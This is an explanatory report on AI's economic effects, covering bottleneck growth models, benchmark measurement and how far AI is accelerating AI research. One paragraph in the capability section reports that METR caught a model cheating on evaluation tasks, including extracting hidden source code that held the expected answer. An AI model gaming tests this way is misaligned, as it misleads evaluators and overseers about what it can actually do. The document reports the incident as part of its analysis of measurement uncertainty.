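One explanation is that people still have to do the steps AI hasn't automated, such as reviewing code, and those steps limit how much gets finished. Demirer and colleagues built a model of software production on this idea. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. But the model assumes that human work limits the later stages, so its good fit doesn't rule out other causes. The company that He and colleagues studied provides more direct evidence, since review became overloaded there as output grew. The company sent much of the review work to automated reviewers, which shows that a bottleneck can loosen.

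Firms also may not have reorganised their work yet to make good use of AI. At the same company, the estimated gain in pull requests was 51% three months after a developer started using AI and 99% after nine months. AI had little measurable effect on projects started before 2022 but raised output by 44% on newer ones, which may be easier to adapt. Chatterji and colleagues conclude from ChatGPT records that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

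But the gain over nine months could also reflect better models. While developers at the company were gaining experience, Anthropic released three new models, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to matter as much as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model releases, which suggests that learning isn't the whole explanation.

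The remaining possibility is that AI systems are less able than tests suggest. A model might pass a coding test and still write code that an expert has to spend an hour correcting. The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 fits this explanation, as does the rising share of new apps that hardly anyone uses. When Baslandze and colleagues asked firms for their main reasons for not investing in AI, 42% said it was too immature and 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it. But firms that haven't invested may know little about what current systems can do.

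All three causes probably contribute, and testing each one requires a different experiment. A large company could randomly give some teams one of the following changes and leave everything else as it was.

| Change | Cause it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More people to review AI's work | Steps that AI hasn't automated | Teams soon finish more, using the same model |
| Time and help to redesign how the team works | Missing reorganisation | Output rises over months, using the same model |
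| A better model | Limited capability | Output rises soon, with the same staff and methods |

The test of a better model needs an extra check, because the model might help by reviewing work as well as by doing it. Experts could grade finished work without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it. If AI did well on benchmarks but its work often failed this blind grading, limited capability would be the more likely cause. If experts rated the work as highly as human work but it was still waiting for approval, the problem would be review.

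Weak output at ordinary firms is evidence about when more advanced AI could arrive only if the cause is AI's limited capability. If AI fails at real work that tests suggest it can do, forecasts based on those tests may be too early. Slow review inside an AI laboratory might also delay research on new models, but sales figures from insurers or retailers are poor evidence of that.

Forecasts based on test scores will be too early if AI does worse in real work, and by how much depends on whether that gap is growing. Suppose tests suggest that AI can complete tasks that take a person eight hours, but in real work it manages only two-hour tasks. If the length it can manage doubles every six months, its real ability is two doublings behind, so the forecast should be one year later, as long as the gap stays the same size. METR's two trials are weak evidence that AI became more useful in real work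 during 2025. Developers in the first trial were 19% slower with AI, while those who returned for the second took 18% less time with it. But the confidence intervals overlap, and nobody has yet run a trial good enough to show whether real performance is keeping up with test scores.

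## Growth models of economic bottlenecks

When AI helped one software company triple its pull requests, reviewers could not keep up. Many growth economists expect something similar in whole economies. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks will limit total output however good AI becomes at the rest.

How much bottlenecks limit growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is above 1, plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another, just as rice can replace bread, but when σ is below 1, it doesn't. A hospital with free, instant diagnosis still needs surgeons, because more diagnoses don't help patients who are waiting for operations.

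### Weak links

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones grow. Food became cheap, but people didn't eat proportionally more of it. They spent more of their income on things like health care and education, which had not become cheaper to provide. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found in American data that uneven productivity growth across industries has slowed productivity growth overall.

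*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds Baumol's observation into a model of automation. The model has a fixed range of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. Machines do a growing share of the tasks and people do the rest, so automation spreads capital across more tasks and concentrates labour on fewer. This raises output only if there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one.

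In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and people still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do have become relatively expensive. If σ is 0.5, for example, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year eventually produces growth of about 2% a year. So an economy can automate almost all tasks over a long period without growth speeding up.

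Charles Jones, one of the three, has since developed the idea under the name "weak links". It draws on Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

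The history of computing supports Jones's argument. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published his article, repeats his comparison of computing power with income growth. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Steady growth alone doesn't prove that weak links held growth back, since useful ideas may also have become harder to find.

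Spending on computers is more direct evidence. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became so plentiful that its price fell faster than its use grew. If computers could easily have replaced everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on them.

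### The ceiling formula

A simple version of the model gives an upper limit on how much AI could raise output. Suppose the economy has many equally important tasks and that people do all of them at first. If X is the amount produced of each task, total output Y is a kind of average:

Y = [average of X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Each task starts with one unit of labour, so every X equals 1 and so does Y. For a share s of the tasks, AI then supplies as much as anyone could use, which makes X huge. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and a huge number raised to a negative power is practically zero, so these tasks add practically nothing to the average.

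The workers who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, each of which now gets 1/(1−s) units of labour. The average becomes

(1−s) × [1/(1−s)]^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−s)^(1/σ)

Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the new level of output. Since output started at 1, it has risen by the factor

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −2, so output rises fourfold when half of all tasks become free and a hundredfold when 90% do.

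When σ is 0.5, total output behaves like a car's average speed over a journey with stages of equal length. If half the distance takes no time, the average speed doubles. Having twice as many people work on the remaining tasks is like driving the other half twice as fast, which doubles the average again, so the overall increase is fourfold.

As σ nears zero, the exponent nears −1, and the ceiling on output gains falls to twofold when half of all tasks are automated and tenfold when 90% are. Tasks must then be combined in fixed proportions, like one steering wheel per car, so an unlimited supply of some doesn't raise output by itself. Output rises only because workers freed from the automated tasks do more of the others. As σ nears 1, the ceiling rises without limit.

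The ceiling depends heavily on whether workers move to the remaining tasks, and not everyone who uses these models assumes they do. Jones and Tonetti begin with a calculation that holds the inputs to the remaining tasks fixed, which gives a ceiling of (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), where s is the free tasks' share of total costs. The table compares the ceilings with and without this move, assuming all tasks cost the same at first.

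| Tasks that become free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, and workers move | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 50%, and workers don't move | no gain | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90%, and workers move | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 90%, and workers don't move | no gain | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If no workers moved, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 0.9% if σ is 0.3. These gains are small, but the 2% share covers only what software does today. If cheap software let firms automate insurance claims or tax returns, those tasks would also count toward s.

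Jones and Tonetti make a similar calculation for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume it accounts for half of labour income, or a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, making it free would raise output by 18%, or closer to 19% without their rounding. Conversable Economist attributes a 19% gain to replacing half of all inputs, but that figure fits replacing a third. At the same σ, replacing half would raise output by about 35%.

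Even for a third, 19% is too low a ceiling, because the calculation leaves every displaced accountant and programmer idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%, even with no additional machines. The gain would probably fall between these two figures, because displaced workers would need time to get good at their new jobs.

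### How well economists know σ

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. Nobody has measured how easily all the tasks in an economy can replace one another, so they rely on studies of how easily capital can replace labour. One review of these studies argues for an average of 0.3, while two recent studies found values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper bounds because firms in the data could also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. Demirer and colleagues estimated a similar value, 0.25, for AI and human work in software production.

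These estimates make a σ below 1 likely, but they are much less useful for choosing an exact value, and the ceiling on output depends heavily on that value. If 90% of tasks become free and workers move to the rest, output could rise 27-fold with σ at 0.3 but more than 2,000-fold with σ at 0.7. All the estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and equipment, so they can't show how people would behave if most cognitive work cost almost nothing. Firms would then have a very strong reason to find ways around whatever was still expensive.

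The choice of tasks causes a related problem. A fixed list of tasks suits an economy less well than a factory where somebody has to paint each car, because new technology can let people skip a task, as a video appointment removes the journey to the doctor. Jones and Tonetti handle this by defining tasks broadly and counting new methods as better ways of doing them. By that definition, a technology that gets around a weak link raises s, so any estimate of the share of tasks that AI could make free depends partly on a judgment about how inventive people and AI will be.

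### A ceiling has no date

The formula gives the size of the increase in output but not how long it takes. If output rose fourfold over 50 years, growth would average less than 3% a year, which is fairly ordinary. Over ten years, it would average about 15%, which no large economy has sustained. A hundredfold rise would require growth of nearly 10% a year over 50 years, or 58% over ten. Growth can therefore be very fast for a while despite these bottlenecks, and anyone who expects slow growth has to explain why AI will take a long time to remove each successive bottleneck.

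Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed from past automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several parts of the American economy and estimate which ones machines had taken over by each decade. Across private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Combining this with official productivity data, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

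Jones and Tonetti's model is useful for explaining how automation could drive growth, but its numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgment of how firms worked decades ago. When they halve the automation rate ChatGPT gave them, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then simulate the future under two assumptions. In the first, machines everywhere keep improving at the historical pace for private business. Growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth didn't accelerate. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

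Income can't become infinite, so that date only marks where the equations stop being useful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural limits usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity. The more informative result is that the pace of automation matters more than its endpoint. In the slow simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or must leave 3% of them to people.

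The March 2026 draft says its figures may change, and other drafts seem to have had different ones. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an earlier forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) gives growth of 13% in 2040 for the fastest case, whereas the March draft gives just under 10%. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for.

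That is a disagreement about what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will use it. Jones and Tonetti calibrated both simulations to data on earlier machines, so neither tests what would happen if a company released one system that could do most office work. Their slow simulation is a reasonable forecast if AI continues the trend since 1950, but it is weak evidence that AI will continue that trend.

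### From 0.66% to explosive growth

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. When savings are small, productivity rises by the share of costs that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on them. For example, if AI cut costs by 13% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by about 0.65%.

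The value of σ makes little difference to an estimate this small, because no task becomes so cheap that the others turn into bottlenecks. The share of tasks AI affects and the cost saving on each matter much more. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Both estimates are for the next decade, and neither would be a good guide to an economy in which AI could do nearly all cognitive work.

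Explosive growth requires a feedback loop in which output pays for machines and research, which raise output again. Today the number of workers limits this loop, because twice as many machines with the same number of workers produce less than twice as much. If machines could do every task, doubling them would double output. Improving technology would raise output further, so growth would speed up.

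Aghion and colleagues worked out when growth can explode. If σ is below 1, machines must be able to do every task, because any tasks left to people would eventually limit growth. If σ is exactly 1, growth can explode while people still do half the tasks in both production and research, as long as new ideas raise output strongly enough. Automating production makes growth speed up without limit, provided technology keeps improving. If research is automated too, and existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, output in the mathematical model can become infinite by a finite date.

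Discoveries may instead get harder to make as researchers use up the easier ones. A more capable AI might search better than any scientist, but it couldn't find discoveries that don't exist. Growth can still explode if each discovery improves machines enough. Jones and Tonetti assume in both simulations that discoveries get harder, and growth still explodes in the fast one.

Several later papers examine the same loop. Jones and Tonetti list Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) and Trammell and Korinek among those who think that automating both production and research could lead to explosive growth. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, writes that Trammell and Korinek identify conditions under which extensive automation changes how fast the economy grows and workers' share of income.

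Davidson et al. (2026) extend the theory to several fields of research that help one another, such as chip design and software, and to the extra investment that a larger economy makes possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They state that progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the feedback loops add up to more than 1. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another.

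Suppose a 1% improvement in technology makes research 0.6% more productive by giving researchers better tools. It also raises output by 1%, and the extra money speeds up research by another 0.5%. Together these effects add up to 1.1%, more than the original 1%, so progress accelerates, though neither effect would be enough alone. But the effects can weaken over time. If research came to depend on experiments that only people could run, the total might drop below 1% and the acceleration would end.

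The table sets out the assumptions that divide these forecasts.

| | Acemoglu | Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Models of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | Small over ten years | Rises as it has since 1950 | Rises much faster | All of them if σ is below 1 |
| Role of σ | Minor | 0.3, so remaining tasks slow growth | 0.3, so remaining tasks delay the explosion | At 1 or above, some tasks can stay human |
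| Automation of research | Left out | Gradual | Gradual, with larger effects | Extensive, with strong feedback |
| Building of machines | Not a limit on so small a gain | A fifth of output invested | A fifth of output invested | Must keep up with AI's abilities |
| Result | At most 0.66% in ten years | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 | Growth that keeps accelerating |

Much of the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and the models of explosive growth therefore comes from their assumptions about what AI will be able to do. His forecast could be right for the next ten years and those models for a later period. They would contradict each other only if AI soon became able to do nearly everything, including research, and growth still stayed near 2%.

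### How fast machines and factories could multiply

An economy in which AI could do every cognitive task would still need robots, factories, mines and power stations. The simplest growth equation gives a rough estimate of how fast it could build them. When machines do all the work, and leaving aside improvements in technology, output grows at the rate

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

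Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with 20% of output invested, a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wearing out each year. Each dollar of capital therefore produces $0.40 of output a year. The table applies these figures to a fully automated economy, assuming that the AI systems need little extra capital.

| Share of output invested | Annual output per dollar of capital | Growth per year | Time to double |
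|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.40 | 3% | 23 years |
| 50% | $0.40 | 15% | 5 years |
| 100% | $0.40 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 20% | $0.80 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | $0.80 | 35% | 2.3 years |

If capital stayed as productive as it is today and the investment rate didn't change, full automation would give growth of only 3% a year. To grow by 30% a year, the economy would have to invest nearly 90% of its output, leaving little to consume, or make each dollar of capital produce over four times as much. A mix is more plausible. Investing half of output and doubling capital's productivity would give 35%.

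These figures are averages over very different kinds of capital. Houses and roads make up much of any country's capital, and they don't produce more houses and roads. Machines that mostly make other machines could multiply much faster, at least until metal or electricity ran short. The table also leaves out building time. Even with a single public body in charge, Britain needed about four years to build most of its national grid. The 35% figure is an estimate of what today's kind of capital would allow if people consumed nothing, and better machines could exceed it.

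A single kind of capital, such as computing hardware, can grow much faster than the economy as a whole while it is a small part of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. At that rate, spending that started at 1% of output would take up all of it after five years if output barely grew. Growth in spending on chips will therefore have to slow unless the rest of the economy grows faster. Better chips and more efficient software can still increase the useful computing each dollar buys.

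Some physical processes also improve slowly no matter how much people spend on them. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, which became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, with power stations, whose efficiency has improved modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. If output depends on both, power stations eventually limit growth more than computers do.

People who expect superintelligence soon can reply that it would design much better machines and find new sources of energy. Aghion and colleagues include this possibility in a model that separates cognitive tasks from physical ones. In the model, an AI that keeps improving itself makes productivity in the cognitive tasks explode. Total output also explodes if the AI's intelligence speeds up invention in the physical tasks, but not if productivity in those tasks has a fixed maximum, no matter how intelligent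 the AI becomes.

Economic data can't settle which version is right. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the computer industry improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did, so there is a precedent for fast improvement in physical products. But chips improved largely because engineers made their parts smaller, which can't be done with a bridge or a tonne of wheat. A superintelligence would probably help some physical industries far more than others, and the essential industries that were slowest to improve would become the new weak links.

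### Effects after arrival

All of these models take AI's abilities as given. An economist assumes what share of tasks AI can do, or how fast that share rises, and calculates output. A forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 is therefore not evidence that AGI will arrive late. Jones, for example, expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly but predicts modest economic effects for a decade or two.

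Weak links also don't prevent harm. Jones points out that they may even make the risks arrive sooner, because breaking one link, such as the financial system, can disable the whole chain.

Training more capable AI takes chips, data centres and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, might one day restrict the supply of computing. If developers need far more computing to build AGI, slow construction would delay its arrival as well as its use.

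Cunningham and colleagues also apply this mathematics to AI research, where the tasks include thinking of experiments and running them, and the output is better AI. A weak link among these tasks would delay more capable systems.

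## Capability measurements and forecasts of superintelligence

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive usually start from tests of the best current models. Scores on these tests have risen very fast, but the tests favour work that a computer can grade, and models do much worse on long, messy jobs. People looking at the same models therefore disagree about how close those models are to replacing researchers, let alone to superintelligence.

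### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. It measures the difficulty of each task by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's 50% horizon is h hours, the curve amounts to

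chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 and b is 1. The model would then complete 80% of four-hour tasks, 94% of one-hour tasks and 99% of ten-minute tasks. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the model with two days' work. Nor does it mean that the model works for 16 hours, since the hours are a person's.

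Horizons have grown exponentially. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, after seven doublings, or two years and four months. This extrapolates far beyond the tasks on which METR based the trend.

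The measure also has a ceiling, because researchers can estimate h from the curve only if a model fails enough tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Adding harder tasks is slow and expensive when skilled people have to spend days on each one to provide a human comparison. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones.

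Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts, so a single figure would have meant little.

### Epoch's index and a saturated benchmark

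The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the models' scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks. This lets Epoch add harder benchmarks as scores on the old ones approach the maximum.

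The units of the index are arbitrary, so a model with a score of 160 isn't twice as capable as one with 80. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that five ECI points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the relationship held throughout, the newer model could handle tasks about nine times as long. The index is only as broad as its benchmarks, though, and adding more coding tests would provide little evidence of whether a model can run a hospital.

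ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a benchmark can stop measuring progress. It tests how efficiently models learn to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored less than 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher with the same setup.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the model scored 99.9% with a harness, the software that connects a model to a test, which other developers couldn't use. The same model scored 62.7% with the neutral harness, which is still a very large improvement in six months. But the ARC Prize Foundation cautioned that mastering closed puzzles with fixed rules doesn't prove that a system is AGI.

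### Work that is harder to grade

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards those that succeed. This works best when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or a program that must pass certain tests. Such tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to overrepresent the kinds of work for which training is most effective.

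METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. These are only two kinds of task, but both resemble work AI researchers have to do, such as deciding what is worth measuring and whether an argument is good.

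Superintelligence would have to do far more than pass such tests. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. Their example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The AI would have to beat them reliably in a tenth of the time or less. No benchmark comes close to testing this. A superintelligent system could get a perfect score on tasks that take one person a day, but so could a system that is unable to run a research programme for a week.

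#### Tests based on professional work

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on long tasks in 11 valuable fields, including finance, law, chip design and biology. Models had up to eight hours for each task and worked in realistic settings. In finance, for example, they had to find what they needed among thousands of files. The best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that this was Claude Opus 5.5, which cost about $51 a task on average. Every model scored zero in law, and all but one scored zero in finance.

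Some of the low scores reflect safety filters rather than lack of ability. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, GPT-6 Astra would have come first. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and they benefit if models appear to need more training. GDPx is still useful evidence that a model can master one kind of difficult test and fail most of another.

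OpenAI reports more favourable results on another test, which the firm Artificial Analysis built from real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The two results don't contradict each other, because answering a question is usually a smaller job than completing an eight-hour project. Consistency over five attempts is a better guide to usefulness than one success, because an employer has to know when to check the answer.

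Naam uses records of work inside AI companies, which are even closer to paid work. He finds that AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the ratio stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, AI's performance on real work would lag behind its benchmark performance by about 20 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

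These figures are estimates too, and Naam raised OpenAI's to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap also arises because METR bases its horizons on generally skilled programmers, and an expert can sometimes do a task up to ten times as fast. Correcting for this would leave real work behind by a factor of three or four. If staff gave better models harder jobs, success rates could also stay flat while the models improved. The records are strong evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do unaided in a company, but weaker evidence about how fast the gap is growing.

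### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI could reach superintelligence sooner if it did more of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on this, but the figures measure quite different things.

| What the company measured | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity with AI | About 4 times in spring 2026 and 12 times in October, with newer models | Whether the whole company progressed that much faster |
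| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day | About 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Whether the code led to better models |
| How often Anthropic's AI made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025 | Choices that are hard to score |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding | 100 times as large after six months | What the AI achieved with it |

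The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because some people use it whenever AI helps to improve AI, and others only once AI has taken over the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and distinguish several possibilities. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. An acceleration is self-sustaining if it would continue even if an AI company stopped adding staff and computing power. Neither implies the other. For example, fully automated research could still slow down if discoveries became harder to make.

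#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own claims about how much AI was speeding up their research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true speedup could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

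METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which included unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic progressed twice as fast as before with AI's help and would have progressed 1.2 times as fast without it, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

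The factor of 1.7 is far less than the factor of 12 that staff reported for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the self-reports came from informal polls and interviews, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. The difference between 12 and 1.7 resembles what Demirer and colleagues found for software, where large increases in code led to much smaller increases in releases.

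The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding could be true even if METR is right about training compute, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

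Other researchers also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

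The assessment did show the value of outside access. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Routine evaluations give outsiders less freedom. When METR tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research, it had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary (METR, 2026).

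In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, since METR saw no clear bottleneck. METR was more cautious: it saw no evidence of a major obstacle over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Its researchers also learnt that AI was still mainly assisting people, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR's assessment is good evidence that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company by late 2026, but much weaker evidence that the speedup would keep growing.

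### When the feedback would sustain itself

The pace of research could double without the feedback becoming self-sustaining, because Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues work out what would have to happen for progress to keep accelerating without those additions. Their condition is

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from better algorithms > 1

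The first term is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1. The third term is about 6.5, which means doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

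A laboratory might double its algorithmic efficiency and gain those 4.5 ECI points in its next model. If that model doubles the laboratory's research productivity, progress continues at the same percentage rate without more staff or chips, and a larger productivity gain accelerates it. For productivity to double, each ECI point must raise it by about 15%.

Anthropic's staff reported that AI had raised their research productivity fourfold by the spring of 2026. That is about 9% for each of the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research productivity by about 48%, but the loop requires 100%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore find that the loops are not yet strong enough, even with the fourfold gain, which they think is very likely an overestimate.

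This finding depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year but also list one of tenfold, and Genewein and colleagues cite sixfold. The table shows the strength of the loop under each estimate, with Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions unchanged. A value above 1 means that progress would accelerate by itself.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Strength if AI made research 4 times as productive | Strength if AI made research 2 times as productive |
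|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6 times | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and even that may be too favourable. It assumes that research effort has tripled each year, but OpenAI's growing use of AI for coding suggests that effort has recently grown faster. The smaller gain in METR's assessment suggests a result well below the threshold. But these estimates are averages over more than a year of progress, and a new ECI point may now add more to research than an earlier one did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

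#### What could block it

Human labour could become the bottleneck if AI writes code and runs experiments well but can't decide which experiments matter. METR's tests of judgment suggest this is a real possibility. Each additional AI worker would then help less, just as additional code helped less at the company where human reviewers couldn't keep up.

Computing power could also run short. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training of released models. If a laboratory has only enough computing power to test ten ideas, a thousand new ones are of limited use. Many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large models, so a company might need more computing power for training before it could benefit from AI's discoveries. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects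 in the first three months of 2026.

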